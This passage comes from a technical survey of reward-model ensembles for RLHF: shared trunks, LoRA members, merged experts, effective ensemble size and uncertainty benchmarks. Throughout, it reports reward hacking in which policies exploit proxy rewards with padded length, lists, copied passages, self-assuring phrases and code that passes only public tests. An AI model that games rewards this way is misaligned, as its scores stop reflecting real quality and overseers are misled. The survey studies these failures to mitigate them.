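*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of a shared trunk in a large language model. It uses an ensemble of policies rather than reward models, so its results show the resources the architecture needs but not whether reward models that share a trunk are robust to exploitation.

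The two kinds of ensemble are related, however. The policy that best balances a reward r against a KL penalty of strength β makes each response more or less probable according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + constant

where the constant depends only on the prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward function, and policies that differ imply different estimates of the reward. POETS uses these differences for exploration. A randomly chosen member writes each response, so the system keeps trying different ideas while the members disagree.

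All the members share the transformer, including its output layer, and each adds its own low-rank branch to that layer, with a default rank of 128. The system runs the shared trunk once and feeds the result to every branch. It then sums the branches' gradients and backpropagates the sum through the trunk once.

Menet and colleagues measured the cost while training Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with one GPU:

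| Members | Peak memory | Writing responses | Training step | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.0 GB | 81.4 s | 36.6 s | 118.0 s |
| 4 | 118.0 GB | 81.4 s | 38.6 s | 120.0 s |
| 8 | 124.9 GB | 81.1 s | 41.1 s | 122.2 s |
| 16 | 135.5 GB | 81.0 s | 46.1 s | 127.1 s |

Using 16 members increased running time by 7.7% and memory by 16.8%. Running time rose so little largely because only one member writes each response, which keeps the writing stage from slowing down. In a reward model ensemble, every member scores every response, so the training step, which took 26% longer with 16 members, is a fairer comparison.

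Sharing the trunk made it harder to keep the members different, and four settings mattered:

- **Learning rate.** The branches had to learn much faster than the trunk, at 100 to 2,000 times its learning rate in the three main search tasks. In the best runs, the members' disagreement came close to its maximum within the first 5% of training and then slowly declined.
- **Rank.** Raising the rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased the members' diversity, and ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best results.
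- **Bootstrapping.** For each member, every response receives a random whole-number weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which has much the same effect as sampling with replacement. Without these weights the members were much less diverse.
- **Number of members.** Performance improved with size but levelled off beyond about eight members.

The need for bootstrapping seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that it lowered accuracy. On the AlexNet-type network, an ensemble with different random starts scored 59.9% and a bootstrapped one scored 57.5%, because each bootstrapped member missed over a third of the data. But they also noted that random starts don't produce enough diversity in shallow models, and a head that branches only at the output layer is about as shallow as a model can be. A reward model that splits several layers below the output may need bootstrapping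 less.

The effect of rank doesn't carry over directly either. A policy's output layer produces a score for each of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a higher rank gives a branch more ways to change those scores. A reward model outputs one number, so any low-rank branch on its final layer reduces to a single vector of weights, and the design becomes an ordinary multi-head ensemble with linear heads. To benefit from rank, a reward model would need branches inside its upper transformer layers, where the cost formula applies.

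There is some evidence that the members' disagreement was informative. On three drug-design tasks, it correlated with the squared error at between 0.47 and 0.50, where perfectly calibrated estimates could reach at most 0.58. But POETS receives the true reward for every response it generates, so its members can keep correcting their mistakes. In RLHF, the reward models usually stay frozen while the policy moves away from their training data.

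The closest test of exploitation used programming problems. Menet and colleagues trained each policy on a few public tests per problem, then checked its code against a much larger private set. Ordinary GRPO improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones, while the gains from POETS carried over. However, the GRPO policy in this test had a fast-learning branch on its output layer, which probably made it overfit more. POETS also explored instead of scoring conservatively. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the trunk may give worse uncertainty estimates than a full ensemble, which they considered too computationally demanding to run.

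### Merging the members back into one model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) splits a reward model for training and then merges it, so that scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. UMM-RM makes eight copies of the feed-forward network, called experts, and shares the rest. One expert processes every token, and a small router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven, depending on the configuration. This is called a mixture of experts.

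After training on preference data, the method averages the experts' weights into one ordinary feed-forward network. The always-active expert gets 75% of the weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs determines how the other seven divide the remaining 25%. Fu and Xue describe the merger only as an approximation inspired by ensembles. The networks are nonlinear, so averaging their weights isn't the same as averaging their scores.

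With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, they measured these costs:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Mixture of experts, unmerged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Four full models | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| UMM-RM, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

They then trained policies with PPO. Under the single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed while the proxy score kept climbing. Under UMM-RM, the gold score peaked higher and ended well above the single model's, though it still declined after the peak. UMM-RM versions trained with four or six routed experts also generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four full models, whether the ensembles combined their scores using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty.

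The differences were smaller when a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the judge. It preferred the six-expert version to the full ensemble's minimum in 28% of comparisons and preferred the minimum in 12%, with the rest tied. Against the ensemble's mean, the six-expert version won 22% of comparisons and lost 18%, while the four-expert version won 12% and lost 17%.

The gold model, which had 13B parameters, may have learned some of the same labeling mistakes as the proxies because it was trained on the same preference data. The baseline was also weak, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the method would perform against a good reward model. In a separate accuracy test, the single TinyLlama reward model chose the more helpful response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while six-expert UMM-RM did so 57.6% of the time.

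The results also depended on the weight of the always-active expert. At 10%, the policy clearly exploited the reward model, and at 90%, it had the lowest final gold score of the four settings tested. At the default of 75%, each of the other experts contributes less than 4% on average. All eight experts start from the same parameters, so averaging may help partly by shrinking the changes made in training. This would be a simpler effect than combining experts that score responses differently. Scaling down the changes in a single reward model by a similar amount would test this explanation.

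Whatever the reason for the improvement, UMM-RM gives only one score per response, so there is no disagreement left to penalize.

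## Whether members that share parameters still disagree where it matters

Separate heads, adapters or upper layers give each ensemble member some parameters of its own, and the members usually disagree about some responses. The ensemble can prevent overoptimization only if they disagree about the bad responses that a policy learns to produce as training raises its score.

### Three meanings of diversity

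Diversity in an ensemble limits exploitation only when the members make different errors. Researchers who call an ensemble diverse may mean this, or they may mean that its members have different parameters or give different scores.

Differences in parameters are the easiest kind to produce between ensemble members, and the nuclear-norm term in UP-RLHF directly encourages them. But members with very different adapters can still give the same scores.

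The conservative rules depend on differences between members' scores, called functional diversity. But these scores can differ for reasons unrelated to quality, such as different zero points or dropout noise.

A member's error is its score minus the true quality of the response. Suppose two members score a response 4.5 and 5.5 when its true quality is 0. Their scores differ by only 1 point, but both overrate the response by at least 4.5. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true quality and leaves only the difference between the two errors, which gives no information about the error they share.

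### The case against sharing

The argument against low-cost ensembles has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A conservative rule lowers a score only where the members disagree.
2. Members with a common trunk inherit its errors.
3. A policy under optimization finds responses that exploit those errors.
4. Therefore the members agree about these responses, and the ensemble overrates them much as a single reward model would.

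If every ensemble member gives a response the same score, any rule for combining the scores returns that score. Combining the scores also doesn't remove an error that all members share. Suppose each of five members has an error made up of a shared part c and an individual part, and the individual parts are independent and normal with standard deviation s. The minimum score is then on average 1.16s below the mean score, whether c is 0 or 10.

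Heads on a shared trunk necessarily have one kind of error in common. If the trunk gives two responses the same features, each head must score them equally, so adding heads can't help separate a correct proof from one with a subtle mistake when the trunk's features don't distinguish them. Other errors come from how a head weights good features, and these can differ between heads. LoRA members have more freedom to disagree because each adapter can change the features.

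*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a base model's tendencies survive even full fine-tuning. It compares ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma models favored words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning procedure were identical, and it was already present in the base models' word probabilities.

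Neither preference is necessarily an error, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary responses. But if a base model has an unwanted preference, all the members built on it will probably have it too. Five adapters on Llama would then agree where a Llama model and a Gemma model would disagree.

The third premise is about what policies do in practice, so only experiments can settle it. There is reason to expect it, though, because a conservative rule removes much of the reward for responses that only some members overrate. Optimization then increasingly favors responses that all members overrate, since those keep their reward.

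Defenders of parameter sharing can reply that the harmful errors may instead come from the heads, or from features whose effect on reward the training pairs don't determine, such as a writing style that never varied within a pair. Members initialized with different random weights can still disagree in these cases even if they share the whole trunk, so sharing would not remove the useful disagreement. This is consistent with the result of Ahmed and colleagues, whose three heads did about as well as three full reward models.

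### A toy case

Suppose a trunk has only two features, the quality of a response and its length, and people care only about quality. In every training pair, the better response is also longer, and the gap in length equals the gap in quality. Training on these pairs therefore can't separate the effects of the two features. Two heads each learn quality and length weights of (1, 1), plus a small leftover from their random starts. If the leftover is 0.1 × (1, −1) in one head and −0.1 × (1, −1) in the other, their weights are (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). Both heads fit the training pairs equally well.

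The policy now writes a response with 5 units of extra length and no extra quality. The heads score it at 4.5 and 5.5, so the minimum is 4.5. Both heads give a score of 4 to a better response with 2 extra units each of quality and length. Taking the minimum therefore ranks the padded response above the better one.

The heads disagree in the undetermined direction, as the reply predicts, but not by enough. Both heads learned a weight of 1 on length from the data, which adds 5 points to each score, and the leftovers change this by only half a point. Two full reward models trained on the same pairs could easily learn the same weight.

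A stronger penalty on disagreement doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation of the two scores is 0.5, so it would take a penalty of ten standard deviations to bring the padded response down to 0. But a response with 5 units of extra quality and no extra length scores 5.5 and 4.5, which has the same mean and standard deviation, so the penalty would erase that real improvement too.

Larger leftovers make the ensemble safer but have a drawback of similar size. With a leftover of 1 instead of 0.1, the weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so one head values only quality and the other only length. The padded response then scores 0 and 10, so its minimum is 0, but the excellent short response also has a minimum of 0. This ensemble rewards only responses in which quality and length rise together, as they did in the training data. A developer can produce larger leftovers with stronger anchoring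 or a wider random start, but in a real trunk this also adds random preferences in every other direction that the training pairs don't constrain.

Collecting new labels works better. Suppose people compare two responses and prefer the one with 1 more unit of quality and 1 less unit of length. The first head gives this preference a probability of 55% and the second gives it 45%, so training on such pairs raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on length in both heads.

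### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Correlation between the members' errors determines how much averaging helps. If k members have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their mean error is

Var(mean error) = σ² · [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the k correlated ones:

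effective size = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The last row is 1/ρ, the upper limit for any number of members. Three members with a correlation of 0.9 reduce the typical error by about 3%, and five with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it by about 23%. The 1/√n rate that Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved assumes independent members. With correlated members, the standard deviation of the mean error is at least σ√ρ, however many heads a developer adds.

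The formula applies when the ensemble averages its members' scores. If it takes the lowest score instead, how far that score falls below the members' mean depends on the spread between members, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). For five members with normal errors, this gap averages about 0.82σ when ρ is 0.5 and 0.37σ when ρ is 0.9.

An ensemble can have a small effective size even when its members share no parameters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation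 could not raise the number above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

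Afrin and Shihab measured reward models in a setting closer to RLHF. Four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5, and two models from the same family had one between 1.09 and 1.16. Members that share a trunk will probably be more alike than these models, though that is an inference.

These last figures may be too low, for a reason that Afrin and Shihab prove. They had no direct measure of true quality, so they calculated each member's error by subtracting the score of another reward model, the reference, from the member's score. Any noise in the reference score enters every calculated error and looks like an error the members share. Suppose four members have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference's noise also has a variance of 1. Each calculated error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance of 1. The correlation appears to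 be 0.5 and the effective size 1.6, although the true values are 0 and 4. A second reference with independent noise would solve this, because the covariance between one member's error against the first reference and another member's error against the second includes neither reference's noise.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to detect shared errors from some clever statistic of the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions. They write the scores of the members for a response as

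r_i = q + b_i + e_i

where q is the true quality, b_i is member i's constant offset for the prompt, and e_i is its error on this particular response. Now take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero. Replace q with q + h, and every e_i with e_i − h. All the scores stay exactly the same, although the true quality and the errors have changed.

Suppose all five members of an ensemble give a long answer a score of 5. The answer may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 0 and every member overrates it by 5 points because it is long. The scores are the same in both cases, so their minimum, standard deviation and correlations are too. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as new human judgments or a program that checks the answer.

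This result also applies to full ensembles, so sharing parameters doesn't create the problem, though it can increase the number of these undetectable errors.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how far such errors can mislead best-of-K sampling, which is best-of-n with K responses. The overstatement is the ensemble's mean score for the selected response minus its true quality. On average it is at most

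average offset + √(2v · log K)

Here v limits how widely the mean error can vary between responses. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance σ² divided by the effective size. With σ = 1, an average offset of zero and 16 responses, the bound is 2.35 for a single reward model. It falls to 1.05 for five independent members, but only to 1.82 for five members with a correlation of 0.5.

The ensemble's bound reaches the single model's 2.35 when the number of responses searched equals 16 raised to the power of the effective size. That is about a million responses for five independent members, about 100 for five members with a correlation of 0.5, and fewer than 20 for three members with a correlation of 0.9. An ensemble with strongly correlated errors therefore allows almost no more optimization than a single model.

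These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement can be much smaller. They assume that the same v holds for every response in the search. A policy trained with PPO may move toward responses where the errors are larger or more closely correlated. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

In their own test, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five reward models to choose a solution, instead of just one, clearly reduced the overstatement but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement was clearly better than taking the mean. This is weak evidence about the rules for combining scores because the small model rarely solved a problem, but we would expect these results if the reward models shared most of their remaining errors.

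### What Gleave and Irving's members had in common

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement between ensemble members was a poor guide to error. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuning then changed the entire network. The members shared no parameters after training, so this was a full ensemble and the result is not direct evidence about shared trunks. Ahmed and colleagues wrongly describe the design as one backbone with different linear heads.

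The members also trained on different data. For each member, every comparison had an equal chance of getting a weight of 2 or 0, so each member used about half the dataset. The models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and predicted which of two summaries people would prefer.

To measure errors without the noise in human labels, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the feedback and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, then tested whether the members disagreed most where their combined prediction was furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Training members on different samples of the data made no significant difference.

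They also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label. This worked no better than choosing at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they didn't test members from different pretrained models. They suggested that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, which would favor designs that need little compute per member. Adding members does give a more precise measure of the spread of scores, but it can't reveal error that all the members share. The correlation between spread and error may therefore level off well before it becomes useful.

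Giving ensemble members separate parameters doesn't guarantee that their disagreement will be informative. The full ensemble's disagreement was not very reliable in this test, so a developer who replaces a full ensemble with several heads may lose less than it seems. However, the test used ordinary summaries, and disagreement may be more informative when a policy writes responses far from the training data.

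### Different pretraining, different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the part of the text corpus used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

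The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, but they disagreed much more about responses selected for a high score. At 3 billion parameters, two reward models chose the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they had the same pretraining and in 40% when they had different pretraining.

The most telling measurement compares the scores that different reward models gave to a summary one of them had picked from 64. At 3 billion parameters, the model that picked the summary gave it an average score of 2.88, models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. Members from the same pretraining run therefore revealed only about half as much overrating as members from other runs, and less than a third as much at the two smaller sizes. This strongly supports the premise that members inherit errors from a common base, even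 when every layer of each member is fine-tuned separately. Freezing the base gives training fewer opportunities to remove those errors.

The difference also affected response quality. Each ensemble had five members, and the results below use their mean score. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data evaluated the responses.

| Test | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
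|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 3B: win rate over the initial policy | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, PPO, 220M, KL penalty 0.05: evaluator's score | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Helpfulness, PPO, 220M, KL penalty 0.025: evaluator's score | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

In the last two rows, halving the KL penalty lowered the score in every column, so none of the ensembles stopped overoptimization. But the score fell by only 0.5 with different pretraining, compared with almost 1.5 with the same pretraining. When 3B reward models trained a policy to summarize under the weakest penalty, however, the two types of ensemble scored almost the same with the mean, 2.36 and 2.37.

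A second evaluator, a general language model not trained on the preference data, found more reward hacking than the first. The first evaluator was trained on the same labels as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. It would miss any errors it shared with them, and those errors matter most for shared-parameter designs.

### Errors that survive every kind of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which policies exploited even the ensembles with different pretraining:

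- On helpfulness, about half the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied passages from the source that were about twice as long.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the training data, so the presence of a list alone did not predict the label. Yet when a separate policy was trained on each of the five members, three of the policies adopted lists, as did the policy trained on the mean. The other two members apparently gave less reward for lists, so a rule more conservative than the mean might have helped here. It would have had less effect on the short summaries, since training on any one of the members also produced them.

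These members had no pretrained weights in common, so their shared errors must have come from the labels, the type of pretraining text or the architecture. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses and overconfident far from it. When a policy moves far enough from that boundary, all the members may extrapolate the same trend.

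An experiment with different models had a similar outcome. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer yes when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become repetitive and full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

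Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run. The policy had learned patterns that most of the evaluators rewarded, even though the evaluators came from separate developers.

They didn't test taking the minimum score, but averaging log probabilities is already somewhat conservative. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% probability of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, this method gives 31%, whereas an ordinary average gives 75%. The evaluators were general language models answering a question, and reward models trained on preferences may have different weaknesses.

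Giving the evaluator outside information did work. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. For tasks without a correct answer, the nearest equivalent would be to collect new human preferences on the policy's latest responses.

### What sharing parameters gives up

These results limit the case against low-cost ensembles as well as supporting it. A full ensemble already shares many errors, so sharing parameters only makes things worse for errors on which separately fine-tuned members would have differed. The table sets out which errors can differ between members, given how each design works:

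| Source of the error | Heads on one trunk | LoRA members | Full ensemble from one pretrained model | Full ensemble from different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start of the head | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Fine-tuning of the layers below the head | Shared | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Pretraining run | Shared | Mostly shared | Mostly shared | Can differ |
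| Preference labels and type of pretraining text | Shared | Shared | Shared | Mostly shared |

Compared with an ordinary full ensemble, heads on one trunk lose mainly the differences in the second row. LoRA members keep some of these differences, though an adapter can make only low-rank changes. The differences in the first row can also disappear if linear heads on a frozen trunk converge to the same weights.

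The table does not show how large the loss is. To measure it, researchers could collect responses from a policy late in training, have people judge them, and compare ρ for heads, adapters and full reward models trained on the same data. A small difference would mean that full ensembles waste most of their extra computation. A rough estimate may be practical, but a guarantee requires too much data. When Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the shared error from 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

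A team with limited memory and compute could also use two trunks from different developers, with several heads on each. By the table's figures, this ensemble would take up 28 GB at 7B and require two forward passes per response, while five full reward models fine-tuned from one base would take up 70 GB and require five. Only the smaller ensemble would have members that differ in their pretraining, where Eisenstein and colleagues found the largest gains. The team would need to put the two trunks' scores on a common scale, and the trunks can still share errors that come from similar text and labels.

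## Published comparisons of accuracy and cost

What each design requires is a matter of arithmetic. For five members built on a 7B reward model, with weights at 16 bits, the calculated requirements are:

| Design | Memory for weights | Forward passes per response |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, for comparison | 14 GB | 1 |
| Full ensemble | 70 GB | 5 |
| Several heads on one trunk | 14 GB | 1 |
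| LoRA adapters on one base | 14 GB + about 42 MB | 5 |
| Separate top 4 of 32 layers | 21 GB | 1.5 |

How well the designs work is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of ensemble with best-of-n and two of them with PPO, but only at one model size and with three members per ensemble. *RewardUQ* covers more methods and model sizes, but doesn't optimize a policy against any of the reward models. Neither paper includes an ensemble whose members branch partway up the network.

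### Full, multi-head and LoRA ensembles side by side

Zhang and colleagues took their models and data from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF experiments. The policy was a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the reward models started from the same network. The researchers compared a single reward model with a full ensemble, three linear heads on a jointly trained trunk, and three LoRA adapters with a head each. In the main experiments, the reward from each ensemble was the mean of its three scores.

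The LoRA ensemble needed a special recipe. Training adapters directly on the instruction-following model worked poorly, because that network had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. They fine-tuned the whole trunk together with three linear heads, exactly as for the multi-head ensemble, on AlpacaFarm's set of noisy simulated preferences.
2. They froze the trunk, gave each member an adapter, and trained the adapters and heads on AlpacaFarm's human preferences.

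LoRA doesn't reduce training memory in the first stage, because that stage fully fine-tunes the model, which takes about 112 GB for a 7B model. But a developer has to do this only once, rather than once for every member as in a full ensemble.

The best-of-n experiments used 50, 100 and 200 responses per prompt and were repeated with ten random seeds. The PPO experiments used five seeds, with the policy tested every 100 steps. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older GPT-3 baseline. All the ensembles had consistently higher win rates than the single reward model. In best-of-n, the full and LoRA ensembles did best, followed by the linear-head ensemble. In PPO, where the full ensemble didn't fit in memory, the LoRA ensemble did best.

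They also tested the final PPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10:

| Ensemble, as labeled in the study | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ens. of Single" | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear-layer | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA-based | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

LoRA's lead over the linear heads is 0.15 points. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the ± values are standard errors or standard deviations over five runs. If they are standard errors, as in the study's win-rate graphs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16, and a gap this large would often arise by chance. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.07, and the lead is more convincing.

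The source of the first row's score is unclear. The row is labeled "Ensemble of single reward models", the study's name for a full ensemble, and the scores are supposed to come from PPO policies, but Zhang and colleagues say they could not run PPO with a full ensemble. The row may show a policy trained on one ordinary reward model, in which case three linear heads improved the score by only 0.04 and the table contains no full ensemble. Or the score may come from best-of-n, which would make it hard to compare with the others. Until the source is clear, the table can't support the claim that LoRA members beat full reward models.

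The order of the training data is another problem. The LoRA ensemble finished training on human preferences alone, while the other designs had no such final stage. If the human labels were better, that stage could have raised the ensemble's scores even if the adapters contributed nothing. Training the linear heads or a single adapter in the same two stages would test this, but the study did neither.

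Zhang and colleagues also tried a lower bound, subtracting various multiples of the standard deviation from the mean. It did about as well as the mean for both linear heads and LoRA. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for conservative rules on noisy labels, but they sampled up to 12,500 responses, which gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, compared with 4.3 for the 200 samples used by Zhang and colleagues. With fewer samples, a response that one member badly overrates is less likely to appear, so the choice of rule matters less.

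The study's best-of-n results are the more useful ones for choosing a design. They suggest that three adapters can match three full reward models, while three heads perform somewhat worse. Ahmed and colleagues found no such gap under PPO with smaller models. A developer who can run only one pass per response still has good reason to use heads, since they beat the single reward model in both studies.

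### Comparing uncertainty estimates without a policy

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) evaluates the uncertainty estimates themselves. It compares 20 MLP heads on a frozen trunk, a Bayesian linear head on a frozen trunk, eight rank-16 LoRA adapters, and a dropout method. The dropout method trains a policy directly on the preference data and infers a response's reward from how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the initial model. It applies dropout just before the output layer, using 20 random masks to get 20 reward estimates. The masks can share one pass through the trunk, but the method also has to run the initial model.

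The general-purpose base models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The alternatives were Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). It then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

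To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives each score an interval, which is the score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1, and the multiple is 2. If each score has an uncertainty of 0.2, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. If each has an uncertainty of 0.3, the intervals overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, so the prediction isn't confident.

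The ranking score is

score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. With α at 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so overall accuracy has no effect. With α at 1, it is simply the number of confident right predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. *RewardUQ* sets α to 0.2.

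Four imaginary reward models, each tested on 1,000 pairs, show how the score behaves:

| Reward model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 800 (400) | 200 (40) | 0.37 |
| Always confident | 800 (800) | 200 (200) | 0.40 |
| Usually confident when right | 800 (600) | 200 (40) | 0.60 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 900 (900) | 100 (100) | 0.62 |

The two models that are always confident give no information about their uncertainty, since their intervals could have zero width. One of them still scores higher than the cautious model, and the other gets the highest score because it is more accurate. A method can therefore rank well in *RewardUQ* but be of little use for a conservative rule. The framework partly guards against this by first selecting settings with low calibration error and then choosing among them by the ranking score.

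The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the MLP heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, LoRA and dropout both did better than the two frozen-trunk methods. The frozen-trunk methods gained the most from a Skywork base, which raised both their accuracy and their share of confident correct answers.

This finding is practical, but the Skywork bases were trained on 26 million pairs, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. Developers who can download a suitable reward model get this advantage for free, but there may be no suitable model for an unusual task. The heads' uncertainty also gives limited protection against exploitation, because it reflects only the pairs used to train the heads and won't reveal mistakes that the frozen trunk learned from the earlier 26 million.

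The ranking score improved with larger base models, but by less and less. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the larger models' confident mistakes declined more slowly than their confident right answers increased. The calibration of the MLP heads' intervals deteriorated sharply when they used the 32B general-purpose model.

*RewardUQ* reports that all training ran on one machine with four Nvidia GH200 GPUs and 378 GB of GPU memory, but it gives little other information about computing requirements and no separate running times for the methods. The largest models tested with dropout or LoRA had 4 billion parameters. The amount of computation in a forward pass explains this limit for LoRA, since running eight adapters on a 4B model takes about 64 billion operations per token, the same as one pass through a 32B model. A fair comparison at equal computation would therefore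 be between a LoRA ensemble on a 4B model and a set of heads on a 32B model, though the larger trunk takes up 64 GB of memory instead of 8 GB.

The comparison was uneven in smaller ways too. The LoRA ensembles trained on batches of 16 pairs, and the other methods on batches of 64. The interval multiple, which affects which predictions count as confident, was 2 for the MLP heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The search covered 27 combinations of settings each for the MLP heads and dropout, but only nine each for LoRA and the Bayesian head. The Bayesian head's strong results suggest that nine can be enough, though LoRA may have needed more.

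*RewardUQ* deliberately omits reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the many other influences on a PPO run would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This is a reasonable first step, but uncertainty estimates that are good on RewardBench's fixed pairs can still fail on responses that a policy has learned to write because they score well.

### Spending the same budget on one reward model

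An ensemble should also outperform the alternatives a developer could build with the same resources. Multiple heads on one trunk meet this standard easily because the additional heads use almost no resources. The other designs need to be compared with larger single models. A full ensemble of five 7B reward models uses as much memory and computation as one 35B model. Five LoRA members use as much computation as a 35B model but only a fifth of the memory. Splitting the top four layers uses about as many resources as a single 10.5B model.

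A larger reward model usually helps. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembling still helped as the members grew, so each approach adds something the other doesn't. But size is an unreliable guide when models are trained differently, and choosing a better-trained model can help more than choosing a larger one. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs, each made up of a good answer and a flawed one that a reward model might prefer, for instance because it cites authority it doesn't have. InternLM2's 20B reward model chose the good answer 79.9% of the time, and its 1.8B model did so 70.0% of the time. Two smaller Skywork models did better than the 20B model, with 84.1% at 8B and 82.8% at 3B.

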